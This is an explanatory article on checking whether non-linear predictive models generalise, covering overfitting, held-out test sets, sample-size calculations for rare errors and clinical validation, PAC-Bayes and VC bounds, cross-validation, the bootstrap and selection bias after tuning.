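# How to check that non-linear predictive models generalise beyond their training data

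## What does it mean for a model to generalise, and why is a good fit not enough?

A predictive model is a function that takes measurements of a case, called the inputs and written $x$, and estimates something not yet observed about it, called the outcome and written $y$. For example, a bank might use an applicant's income and repayment history to estimate the probability of default, and a hospital might use blood results to estimate the probability that a patient will get worse overnight. A training algorithm builds the model by adjusting it until its estimates are close to the outcomes of past cases. The model generalises to the extent that it also predicts accurately for cases that were not used to build it, and validation is the process of measuring that accuracy.

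Checking that a model generalises is hardest when the model is non-linear. A linear model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, which limits the patterns it can fit. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions (is income above 30,000?) and gives every case in the same final group, or leaf, the same prediction. A random forest averages the predictions of many such trees. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the weights that connect them, which may number in the millions. Models like these can fit very intricate patterns, including patterns that arose by chance in the training data and will not occur again.

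### True risk and empirical risk

Measuring accuracy requires a loss, a number $\ell(f(x), y)$ that expresses how bad the prediction $f(x)$ is when the outcome turns out to be $y$. For quantities the usual choice is the squared loss, $(f(x)-y)^2$. For classes it is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The true risk of a model is its expected loss on a new case from the population $P$:

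$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

The empirical risk is its average loss on the $n$ cases in hand:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

With the zero-one loss, the true risk is the probability of a mistake on a new case, and the empirical risk is the share of mistakes on the training cases. We can quickly compute the empirical risk but not the true risk, because we don't know the distribution $P$ that the cases come from.

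If the cases are i.i.d. (independent and drawn from the same population) and the model was fixed before anyone saw them, the empirical risk is an unbiased estimate of the true risk, and it becomes more precise as $n$ grows. A trained model doesn't meet the second condition, because the algorithm searched a large set of candidate models and chose this one for its low loss on these cases. If 1,000 people each guess the results of ten coin flips, at least one of them will almost certainly get nine or ten right. That person's empirical risk is 0.1 or less, but their true risk is 0.5, like everybody else's. Overfitting is the same effect in a model. The model has fitted chance features of the training data, so it is more accurate on those data than on new cases.

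Classical learning theory ties the gap between empirical risk and true risk to the capacity of the set of candidate models, which is roughly the set's ability to fit any labels whatever (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*). If capacity is finite, then with enough i.i.d. cases the empirical risk is close to the true risk for every candidate at once, including the one the algorithm picks. There is no such guarantee when capacity is unlimited.

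A model can fit its training data perfectly and still predict new cases no better than chance. Efron and Tibshirani (1997), in *Improvements on Cross-Validation*, give an example that they credit to a 1984 book by Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone. Each of 100 people has a recorded height and weight, and a label of 0 or 1 assigned by coin flip. A nearest-neighbour rule predicts anyone's label by copying the label of the most similar person in the data. When the rule is tested on the same 100 people, each person's nearest neighbour is themselves, at distance zero, so every prediction is right and the empirical risk is 0. For a new person, the rule predicts one coin flip by copying another, and the two agree half the time. The true risk is therefore 0.5, and collecting data on a million people instead of 100 would not lower it. Efron and Tibshirani call the error rate on the training data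 the apparent error rate, and attribute its bias to using the same data to construct the rule and to test it.

### Checks on the training data

Statisticians judged models by their training data for decades, and for small linear models this was reasonable. Consider a linear regression with $p$ coefficients and $n$ cases, where the linear form is correct and the outcomes carry random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. On average, the squared error is $\sigma^2(1 - p/n)$ on the training data and $\sigma^2(1 + p/n)$ on fresh outcomes at the same inputs. The gap, $2p\sigma^2/n$, is known in advance. With 5 coefficients and 1,000 cases, it is 1% of the noise variance, so the training error is very close to the error on fresh outcomes.

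Penalties based on the number of parameters correct for what remains. The best known is the Akaike information criterion, $\mathrm{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L$, where $k$ is the number of fitted parameters and $L$ is the probability that the fitted model assigns to the observed data. A lower AIC is better. For a linear regression with known noise variance, the $2k$ term equals the gap above.

By the same criterion, the coin-flip rule has an AIC of 0, the best score attainable, because it gives every observed label a probability of 1 ($\ln L = 0$) and has no fitted coefficients ($k = 0$). A model that correctly gives each label a probability of one half scores about 139 on 100 cases, which is worse. One could object that the rule stores 100 labels and that each ought to count as a parameter. Its AIC would then be 200, and the correct model would score better. The ranking therefore depends on how parameters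 are counted, and for flexible models there is often no agreed way to count them. Even one parameter can be too many. Sterkenburg and colleagues recall the family of curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, which has a single adjustable number but infinite capacity, because a large enough $\alpha$ makes the curve oscillate as fast as needed to fit the data.

The other familiar checks weaken in a similar way. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the outcome that a fit accounts for. A regression of pure noise on $p$ irrelevant inputs, with $n$ cases, has an average $R^2$ of $p/(n-1)$, which is 0.005 for 5 inputs and 1,001 cases, and 0.5 for 500 inputs. In low dimensions, residual plots, which show the errors that remain after fitting, can reveal a curve that a straight line missed. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, reports simulating a regression with seven inputs and a controlled amount of non-linearity,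 where standard goodness-of-fit tests did not reject the linear model until the non-linearity was extreme. He also recalls William Cleveland, a founder of residual analysis, admitting in 1993 that it could not uncover lack of fit beyond four or five dimensions. If a model fits its training data perfectly, every residual is zero, so a residual plot reveals nothing.

Much of classical statistical theory concerns in-sample error, meaning error on new outcomes at the same inputs as before, but a bank's next applicant has new inputs as well. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (Curth, 2024) shows that every model that fits its training data perfectly has the same in-sample error, $2\sigma^2$, so this measure cannot distinguish the useful ones from the useless ones. Curth also simulated nearest-neighbour rules on 100 training cases with five inputs. When the data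 had no noise, copying the single nearest case gave zero error at the old inputs, but averaging several neighbours did better at new inputs. A model can therefore overfit even noise-free data, because the nearest training case may differ too much from the new one.

### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) demonstrated these concerns in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, using standard image-recognition networks and CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They trained each network twice, once on the true labels and once with every training label replaced by a random one, keeping network size and training settings the same. The figures below come from runs without data augmentation or weight decay, two common safeguards against overfitting.

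| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

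The same network reaches essentially the same training accuracy on random labels as on true ones. Three networks of broadly similar size all fit the true labels perfectly, but their test accuracies ranged from 52% to 86%, where chance on ten classes is 10%. On the larger ImageNet collection, a network fitted about a million random labels from 1,000 categories with 95.20% accuracy. Training on random labels took longer only by a small constant factor, so training time would not have revealed the problem either. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) write in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?* that we may learn "nothing at all" about test performance from training performance.

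The experiment rules out the explanation that training reaches only a small, simple subset of the models the networks can express. If that were so, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, the networks would have failed to fit the random labels and their training error would have been high. Data augmentation and weight decay do not explain the networks' generalisation either. Together they raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, but the network generalised quite well without them.

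### Perfect fits that predict well

Textbooks had taught that test error falls as a model grows, then rises as the model overfits. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that it can fall again in still larger models. They fitted models with varying numbers of random features to 10,000 handwritten digits. Test error fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, where the model first fitted the training data perfectly but could not classify new digits at all. With more features, the error fell below its earlier minimum. They found the same "double descent" in neural networks and random forests. Their explanation is that a larger model has more ways to pass through every training point, and that the training procedure picks a smooth one. In a small illustration with ten data points, a fit with 40 features needed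 weights of overall size 695, while a fit with 4,000 features needed only 159.

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, dispute part of this. In the forest experiment, the parameter count grows first by adding leaves to a single tree and then, once that tree can grow no further, by adding more trees to the average. Each kind of growth on its own gives an ordinary error curve. By switching from leaves to trees earlier or later, they could move the peak or remove it. When they replaced the raw count with the effective number of parameters that a model uses on unseen cases, the second descent disappeared for trees, boosting and linear regression. Their analysis does not cover deep networks. The practical point still holds, because these forests fit the training data perfectly and predict well.

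According to Curth, a random forest can fit noisy training data perfectly and still predict well because it behaves differently at old and new inputs. At a training case, it reproduces the recorded label, including any noise. Between training cases, it averages over several neighbours, which smooths out the noise. This only helps when new inputs differ from the training inputs. If a lender records only age band and region, new applicants will have exactly the same recorded inputs as past ones, and the forest will reproduce the memorised noise in its predictions.

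There is still no complete explanation of why neural networks generalise. Sterkenburg and colleagues (August 2026) find that the leading accounts appeal to the simplicity of the particular model that training selects, but that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity to accuracy on new cases. Neither a perfect training score nor the number of parameters shows whether a model will generalise, so its accuracy has to be measured on cases that were not used in training.

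### Outside the range of the data

Flexible models also differ in what they predict where there were no training cases. A tree splits only at thresholds inside the range of its data, so any case beyond the last threshold receives the same prediction as the cases at the edge. *Beyond the exoplanet mass-radius relation* (2019) uses a random forest to predict a planet's radius from properties of the planet and its star. With the other inputs held constant, the predicted radius of the planet GJ 357 b was the same for every stellar mass above 1.6 times the Sun's. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) explains that each forest prediction is also a weighted average of training outcomes, so it can never fall outside their range. A forest fitted to past corn yields cannot forecast a record harvest, and in that paper's yield forecasts random forests failed to beat linear regression. *Forecasting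 with Hyper-Trees* (2024) works around the limit by having the trees set the parameters of a conventional forecasting model, which can then go beyond the training range.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative input and pass positive input through unchanged. They found that the predictions became almost exactly linear just outside the training range. A straight line fitted to the predictions there, along any direction from the origin, always had an $R^2$ above 0.99. The networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root targets. They extrapolated linear targets correctly if the training data covered all directions, but much less well if, for example, one input had been constant throughout training. Xu and colleagues also proved that very wide two-layer networks extrapolate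 linearly.

Networks built from other units extrapolate differently, and their behaviour is hard to guess. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports that a network of GELUs, which are smooth relatives of the ReLU, diverged on both sides, even though the GELU itself flattens out on one side. The same work cites a proof that ReLU classifiers can give arbitrarily high confidence far from their data. Outside the training range, a forest therefore errs because its predictions stay constant, and a network because its predictions diverge. Nothing in either output marks it as an extrapolation, and test cases from inside the training range will not expose the problem.

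### Three data sets and three claims

The standard remedy is to divide the data into three sets before any modelling begins. Modellers fit the model on the training set, then use the validation set to choose among versions of it, for example by comparing hyperparameters (settings fixed before fitting, such as the depth of a tree). They measure the final version on the test set. The validation set cannot replace the test set, because the best of many validation scores is partly luck, as with the 1,000 coin guessers, though to a lesser extent.

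The most common test-set score for models that predict a yes or a no is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose a model gave risks of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 to three patients who fell ill, and 0.5 and 0.2 to two who stayed well. It orders five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUC is more useful than accuracy when outcomes are rare. If one patient in 100 has a disease, a model that predicts everyone is healthy is 99% accurate and has an AUC of 0.5. However, the AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged. It therefore does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

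A high AUC on a test set is evidence only that the model is accurate on new cases from the population that supplied the data, meaning that $R(f)$ is low under $P$. A hospital in another city has a different population, $Q$, with other patients, laboratories and record-keeping habits. The risk under $Q$ can be much higher even if the original test was done correctly. Statisticians call this difference distribution shift, and measuring its effect on the model's risk requires data from $Q$.

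Whether a model improves decisions is a separate question, because it depends on what people do with the predictions. A model may rank patients by their risk of deterioration almost perfectly and still help none of them if its alerts arrive after doctors have begun treatment. A much less accurate model may be worth using where responding is easy and missing a case does serious harm. Showing that a model is useful requires comparing what happens to patients, or borrowers, with and without it.

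## What can a held-out test set prove, and how many cases does it need?

A test set works because it restores the condition that training breaks. Once training has ended, the model is a fixed function $f$, and the test cases had no part in choosing it. The expected loss on each test case is then the true risk, by definition, and the average over $n$ test cases has the same expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{R}_{\text{test}}(f)] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x_i), y_i)] = R(f)$$

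The estimate is unbiased, which means it may be too high or too low in any one test but doesn't tend to be either.

Nothing in that line depends on how $f$ works. With the zero-one loss, each test case is like a flip of a coin that lands on "wrong" with probability $R(f)$, so the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, whether $f$ is a two-line formula or a network with a billion weights. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* (2026) states that when researchers test an existing clinical model on new patients, its complexity is "not of relevance". A single pass over the test images was enough to show that the networks Zhang and colleagues had trained on random labels were guessing.

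### Conditions for the guarantee

The test cases must be independent draws from the population on which people will use the model. Suppose a hospital tests an image classifier on 1,000 scans, ten from each of 100 patients, and the model is either right on all of a patient's scans or wrong on all of them. The hospital then has only 100 independent results, and its margin of error is about three times as wide as it would be with 1,000. The number of independent results can shrink even more when the data are a time series. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (Poudel, 2026) gives a formula for markets that switch between calm and crisis. If a calm market has a 2% chance each day of entering a crisis, and a crisis has an 8% chance each day of ending, 2,500 trading days (about ten years) yield only 26 roughly independent blocks. The formula is conservative,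 but dependence between days certainly reduces the number of independent results.

The labels must also be correct. If 2% of the labels in a yes-or-no task are wrong at random, a model with a true error rate of 5% will show an error rate of about 6.8%, and a perfect model will show 2%. Collecting more test cases narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove this bias. Label errors can also make the measured error rate too low if the model has learned the same mistakes from its training data.

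The guarantee covers one use of the test set, on a model that its builders fixed beforehand. If they adjust the model after seeing the result and then test it again, the test cases have influenced the model. A later section covers how much damage this reuse does in practice.

### How precise is the estimate?

If a model makes 50 errors on 1,000 test cases, its estimated error rate is 5%, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95/1000}$, or about 0.7 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3.6% to 6.4%. (An exact binomial calculation gives 3.7% to 6.5%.) The 95% means that if many teams ran such tests, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test cases, so halving the interval's width takes four times as many cases.

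The formula fails when a model makes no errors, because it gives an interval of zero width. The limit can instead be calculated directly. If the true error rate is $p$, the probability of no errors in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives an upper 95% limit of almost exactly $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. A claim that the error rate is under 1% therefore needs about 300 cases without an error. With one error it needs 473 cases, and with two it needs 628.

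Both calculations use the binomial distribution. Hoeffding's inequality is cruder and more general, since it holds for any loss between 0 and 1 and needs no guess about the error rate:

$$P\left(|\hat{R}_{\text{test}}(f) - R(f)| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

To estimate the risk within one percentage point ($\varepsilon = 0.01$) with 95% confidence, setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives $n = 18{,}445$. This is a worst-case figure. If the error rate is near 5%, the binomial calculation gives about 1,825 cases for the same margin. The binomial calculation is the better choice for planners who have a rough idea of the error rate.

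Hoeffding's inequality is most useful when a team compares several models on the same test set. A margin that is valid for one model is too narrow for the winner, whose score is partly luck. The union bound repairs this by adding up the probabilities of failure: the chance that at least one of $k$ estimates is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $k$ times the chance for one. The required number of cases becomes

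$$n = \frac{\ln(2k/0.05)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

which is about 41,500 for 100 models. The price rises slowly, because $k$ sits inside a logarithm. A million models would need about 87,500 cases. The team must, however, have fixed the list of models before it saw any of the scores.

Detecting a small difference between two models also takes more data than people tend to expect. Suppose one model makes 50 errors on 1,000 cases and another makes 40, with 30 errors common to both. Only the 30 cases that exactly one model got wrong help to show which is better, and they split 20 to 10. Thirty tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

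### Rare errors and the self-driving car

The rule of three becomes forbidding when the tolerable error rate is tiny. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate that they are safe. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Treating each mile as a test case, Kalra and Paddock used the same formula as above, with $R$ for the probability of getting through a mile without a failure and $C$ for the confidence level:

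$$C = 1 - R^n, \qquad n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

With $C = 0.95$, this gives 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Since a real fleet will have some failures, they also calculated the mileage for two claims that are harder to prove.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) |
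|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, after no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| The rate is 20% better than that of human drivers (with an 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

A safer car's failure rate is harder to measure because there are fewer failures to count. If the improvement in the last claim about deaths were 5% instead of 20%, demonstrating it would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test driving alone, and would need other evidence such as simulation and pilot studies.

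Ten years later, these numbers can be compared with a real fleet's record. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel by the end of June 2026. It still publishes no separate result for deaths, because it says the mileage is too small for a statistically significant one. For crashes that caused a serious injury or worse, it reports 95% fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its figures imply about 3 such crashes against an expected 58. The 95% interval for a count of 3 runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so chance can't explain the difference. Kalra and Paddock's numbers were large because they were for detecting a modest improvement in a very rare event. Detecting a large improvement in a less rare event takes far fewer miles.

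These are the company's own figures, and they average over many software releases, whereas the test-set guarantee requires a fixed model. Some outside support comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. In Austin, the overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the small sample makes this hard to interpret.

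One objection to Kalra and Paddock is that they assume nothing is known about the car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher argues that nobody would build a vehicle without extensive precautions, so we should ask how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had. The researcher concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the conclusion depends heavily on that initial confidence. That seems right. Prior evidence can reduce the mileage needed, but it has to be justified too.

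### Clinical models: count the events

In medicine, the scarce cases are usually the patients who have the outcome. To show that a screening model misses fewer than one cancer in 100, testers need about 300 cancers with none missed, according to the rule of three. If one person in 200 has the disease, they must screen about 60,000 people to find that many, and the 59,700 healthy people don't help measure the miss rate.

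The traditional advice for external validation (testing a model on patients from another place or period) therefore sets a minimum number of events. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on repeated samples of different sizes from a large data set. They recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more.

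Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, regard such rules as only a starting point. They recommend choosing an acceptable confidence interval width for each performance measure, calculating the sample size each one requires, and using the largest. Their example is a model that predicts whether adults admitted to hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate, which happened to 43% of them. Estimating the AUC with an interval of width 0.1 requires 347 patients, and estimating the ratio of observed to expected events with an interval of width 0.22 requires 423. The calibration slope requires the most, with 949 patients, of whom 408 would deteriorate, for an interval of width 0.3. This slope is 1 when the predicted risks are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme.

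Small validation studies can make even a perfectly calibrated model look badly calibrated. Riley and colleagues simulated 100 validation studies of 100 patients each, assuming that the covid-19 model was perfectly calibrated. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about 0 to 30% across the studies. With 949 patients per study, the observed risks varied by only about 5 to 15 percentage points over most of the range. Narrowing the interval for the slope to a width of 0.2 would have required 2,137 patients and brought little further improvement.

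The number of events matters most because of its effect on the standard error of the observed-to-expected ratio. For a well-calibrated model, this error is about $\sqrt{(1-\varphi)/E}$, where $\varphi$ is the fraction of patients who have the outcome and $E$ is the number of events in the study. When events are rare, $1-\varphi$ is close to 1, so the standard error is about $1/\sqrt{E}$. *P-POSSUM Falls Short*, a 2025 study of complications after surgery for ovarian cancer, applied Riley's method to three outcomes, assuming an AUC of 0.7.

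| Share of patients with the outcome | Patients needed | Events among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 416 | 208 |
| 20% | 1,538 | about 308 |
| 2% | 18,839 | about 377 |

The number of patients rises 45-fold while the number of events less than doubles. The required sample size also depends on how spread out the model's predictions are. When Riley and colleagues assumed that the covid-19 model's predictions were closer together, as they would be in a more uniform group of patients, estimating the calibration slope took more than 949 patients. They suggest running a pilot study when the spread is unknown.

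### Guarantees from the training data alone

A held-out test set leaves fewer cases for training, and practitioners typically set aside 10% to 35% of their data. Theorists have long tried to avoid this loss by deriving an upper limit on the true risk from the training data alone.

The classical route goes through the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension $d$, which makes the idea of capacity exact. It is the largest number of cases that the set of candidate models can label in every possible way. A linear classifier with nine inputs and an intercept has $d = 10$. For i.i.d. training cases, one standard version of the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for all candidate models at once:

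$$R(f) \le \hat{R}(f) + \sqrt{\frac{d\left(\ln(2n/d)+1\right) + \ln(4/\delta)}{n}}$$

With $d = 10$, 10,000 training cases and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is about 0.095. The bound therefore allows the true error rate to be about 9.5 percentage points above the training error, whereas Hoeffding's inequality applied to 10,000 test cases allows about 1.2 points. For a network that can fit any labels on its training cases, $d$ is at least $n$ and the square root exceeds 1, so the bound is above 100% and gives no information about the error rate. The bound is loose because it has to cover the worst model in the set as well as the one that training found.

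PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") are less demanding. Before seeing the data, the analyst spreads weight over the candidate models; this is the prior, $\pi$. Training produces a second distribution, the posterior $\rho$, and the bound limits the average risk of a model drawn at random from it. *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) draws the contrast with the classical kind, which holds for every model in the set separately. A simple version, due to Olivier Catoni, is

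$$R(\rho) \le \hat{R}(\rho) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi) + \lambda\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \frac{1}{8\lambda n}$$

where KL measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior and $\lambda$ is a positive number that the analyst picks in advance. A model that was already plausible before training costs little, and one that only the data picked out costs a lot.

Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, give an example with two candidate models of equal prior weight and 500 training cases, on which one model makes no errors and the other is wrong half the time. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the four terms of the PAC-Bayes bound are 0, 0.007, 0.030 and 0.025, so the average error rate is at most 6.2%. This guarantee uses no test data, but if a model made no errors on 500 fresh cases, the rule of three would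 give an upper limit of 0.6%.

For neural networks, the difficulty is finding a suitable prior. Picard-Weibel and colleagues show that, for most such bounds, the best attainable guarantee depends only on how much prior weight falls on models with low training error. To guarantee an error rate of 1.5% on 60,000 handwritten digits using Catoni's bound, the prior must give at least $5.3 \times 10^{-12}$ of its weight to models that get fewer than 1.65% of the training digits wrong, but a model that guesses at random has a chance below $10^{-50000}$ of doing so well. Researchers usually solve this problem by training the prior on part of the data and computing the bound on the rest, which then serves much like a test set. In 13 of 14 published results that Picard-Weibel and colleagues re-examined, an ordinary test-set bound gave a tighter guarantee than the PAC-Bayes one.

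Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge an exception, work from 2022 that reached tight bounds with a prior chosen without any data, by favouring networks that can be compressed. They credit the insight about compression more than the PAC-Bayes theory. PAC-Bayes might also be useful for small data sets, where setting cases aside hurts most. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) tested this on artificial classification problems with one input. PAC-Bayes bounds could compete with a test-set bound based on the Chernoff inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's, but were looser than one based on the exact binomial distribution. According to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), a doctoral thesis, the best bounds for neural networks are still significantly weaker than an estimate from a simple split into training and test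 data.

### Choosing models by training-only signals

A loose bound could still be useful if it ranked models correctly. Some property of the trained network, such as how sharply its training loss curves around the final weights, might identify the best of several candidates without any test data. This would help most when the available validation data do not resemble the cases the model will be used on.

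The recent evidence is discouraging. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) compared such measures on small photographs, some deliberately corrupted, and found that measures which track the gap between training and test error on clean images can fail on corrupted ones. Poudel derived a penalty for the mismatch between past and future market conditions and checked it on 25 years of global share indices. The penalty's rank correlation with the real gap in accuracy was 0.729 when the penalty was computed with hindsight, from the proportion of crisis days that followed, but 0.084 when it was computed from the training period alone.

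Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, trained 48 networks at a time to predict properties of molecules, the fitness of protein variants and the response of cells to drugs. They then compared criteria for choosing a model to use on unfamiliar cases: the loss on validation data, the curvature of the training loss, and a new measure that takes little compute, based on the size of the network's internal activations. On the molecular tasks, where validation loss already worked, the new measure correlated with the generalisation gap and was about as good for choosing models. On one protein task, the validation ranking had almost no relation to the true one (a rank correlation of −0.10), and adding the new measure to the validation loss made the chosen models significantly worse.

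This is partly because the loss on new cases is the training loss plus the gap, so a network can have a tiny gap because it fits badly everywhere. On another protein task, the new measure seemed to beat validation in all 20 repetitions. Nagarsekar and colleagues found that in the typical network it picked, 99.8% of the units were dead, outputting zero whatever the input. Such a network predicts roughly the training average for every protein, which gave a low squared error on that task but was useless for telling good variants from bad ones. They advise treating these measures as an auxiliary diagnostic until one of them beats validation data at choosing the model that people will use.

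## How can the same data serve to build, tune and test a model?

If a hospital with 200 patient records sets 60 aside as a test set, only 140 remain for training. If the model's error rate is near 20%, the 60 test cases measure it only to within about 10 percentage points either way. Cross-validation avoids setting cases aside permanently by using every case to train some models and to test another that was trained without it.

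The statisticians Allen, Stone and Geisser independently introduced cross-validation in the 1970s. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* credits Stone with first distinguishing between using it to choose a model and using it to assess one. Using a single cross-validation run for both makes the performance estimate too optimistic.

### The k-fold algorithm

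1. Shuffle the $n$ cases and divide them into $k$ equal parts, called folds.
2. Set one fold aside and fit a model to the other $k-1$ folds.
3. Predict the outcomes in the fold set aside, and record the loss on each case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each fold has had its turn, so that every case has one recorded loss.
5. Average the $n$ losses. This is the cross-validated error.
6. Fit the model once more, to all $n$ cases. This is the model to use.

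The modeller uses the $k$ models from step 2 only to estimate the error, then discards them. Random folds suit i.i.d. cases. Data with several records per patient need grouped folds, and data ordered in time need blocked folds. A later section describes both.

The main drawback of a small $k$ is that the models train on less data than the final one will. With 100 cases, each model trains on 50 if there are two folds and on 90 if there are ten. Models trained on fewer cases usually predict worse, so the estimated error tends to be slightly too high. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022) point out in *Cross-validation* that this bias is negligible when the cases far outnumber the inputs. It can be appreciable for methods that search for a few useful inputs among many, because they may find these inputs with $n$ cases but miss them with slightly fewer.

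A larger $k$ reduces the bias but requires more fits. The largest possible value, $k = n$, gives leave-one-out cross-validation. Some models have a shortcut. For ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, a single fit gives all $n$ leave-one-out errors exactly.

Leave-one-out has a less obvious flaw. Suppose a data set has 50 positive and 50 negative cases, and a useless model ignores the inputs and predicts the share of positives in its training data. When the left-out case is positive, the prediction is 49/99, or 0.495. When it is negative, the prediction is 50/99, or 0.505. Every positive case ranks below every negative one, so the estimated AUC is 0, although the true AUC is 0.5. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) examines this effect. Five or ten folds are the usual compromise. Modellers often repeat the procedure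 with fresh shuffles, which averages out the variation from how the data are divided but not from which cases were sampled.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap draws $n$ cases at random from the $n$ available, with replacement, so some cases appear several times and others not at all. The probability that a given case is missing is $(1-1/n)^n$, or about 0.368 for large $n$. The modeller fits a model to the drawn cases, tests it on the missing ones (the "out-of-bag" cases), and averages the error over many draws. A random forest already trains each tree on such a draw, so computing its out-of-bag error requires no extra fitting.

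Each draw contains only about 63.2% of the distinct cases, so the out-of-bag error tends to be too high. The ".632" estimator compensates by mixing in the error on the training data:

$$\widehat{R}_{.632} = 0.368 \times \text{training error} + 0.632 \times \text{out-of-bag error}$$

The .632 bootstrap estimator, which adds 0.368 times the training error to 0.632 times the out-of-bag error, can underestimate the true error when a model fits its training data perfectly. For the nearest-neighbour rule on coin-flip labels, the training error is 0 and the out-of-bag error is 0.5, so the estimate is 0.316. Efron and Tibshirani used this example in their 1997 paper, where they proposed the ".632+" estimator, which gives more weight to the out-of-bag error as overfitting grows. For this example, it gives the correct value of 0.5.

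*Estimating misclassification error* compared k-fold cross-validation with a hybrid that cross-validates within bootstrap samples. K-fold consistently overestimated the error slightly. The hybrid underestimated it, sometimes substantially, probably because copies of one case can land in both the training and the test folds. The study recommends k-fold.

### Why the best score after tuning is too good

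Most non-linear models have hyperparameters. A reasonable way to set them is to cross-validate each candidate setting and keep the one with the lowest error. However, that lowest error tends to underestimate the error on new data, because selection favours settings that did well partly by chance, just as the best of 1,000 people guessing coin flips looks skilled.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the bias on at least 1,000 simulated data sets. Each had 40 samples in two classes and 6,000 gene measurements that were unrelated to the class. They tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation and tested the tuned classifiers on 20,000 fresh samples.

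| Classifier | Average error of the best setting, by cross-validation | Average true error | Data sets where the estimate was over 20 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken centroids (assigns a sample to the class with the nearest average profile) | 37.8% | 50.0% | 22.2% |
| Support vector machine (separates the classes by the widest possible margin) | 41.7% | 50.0% | 25.3% |

Varma and Simon explain the bias with a simple case. Suppose $m$ settings have the same true error and each estimate is equally likely to fall above or below it. If the estimates were independent, the lowest would fall below the true error with probability $1 - (1/2)^m$, which is 99.9% for ten settings. In practice, the settings are evaluated on the same data, so their estimates are correlated and the bias is smaller, but still downward.

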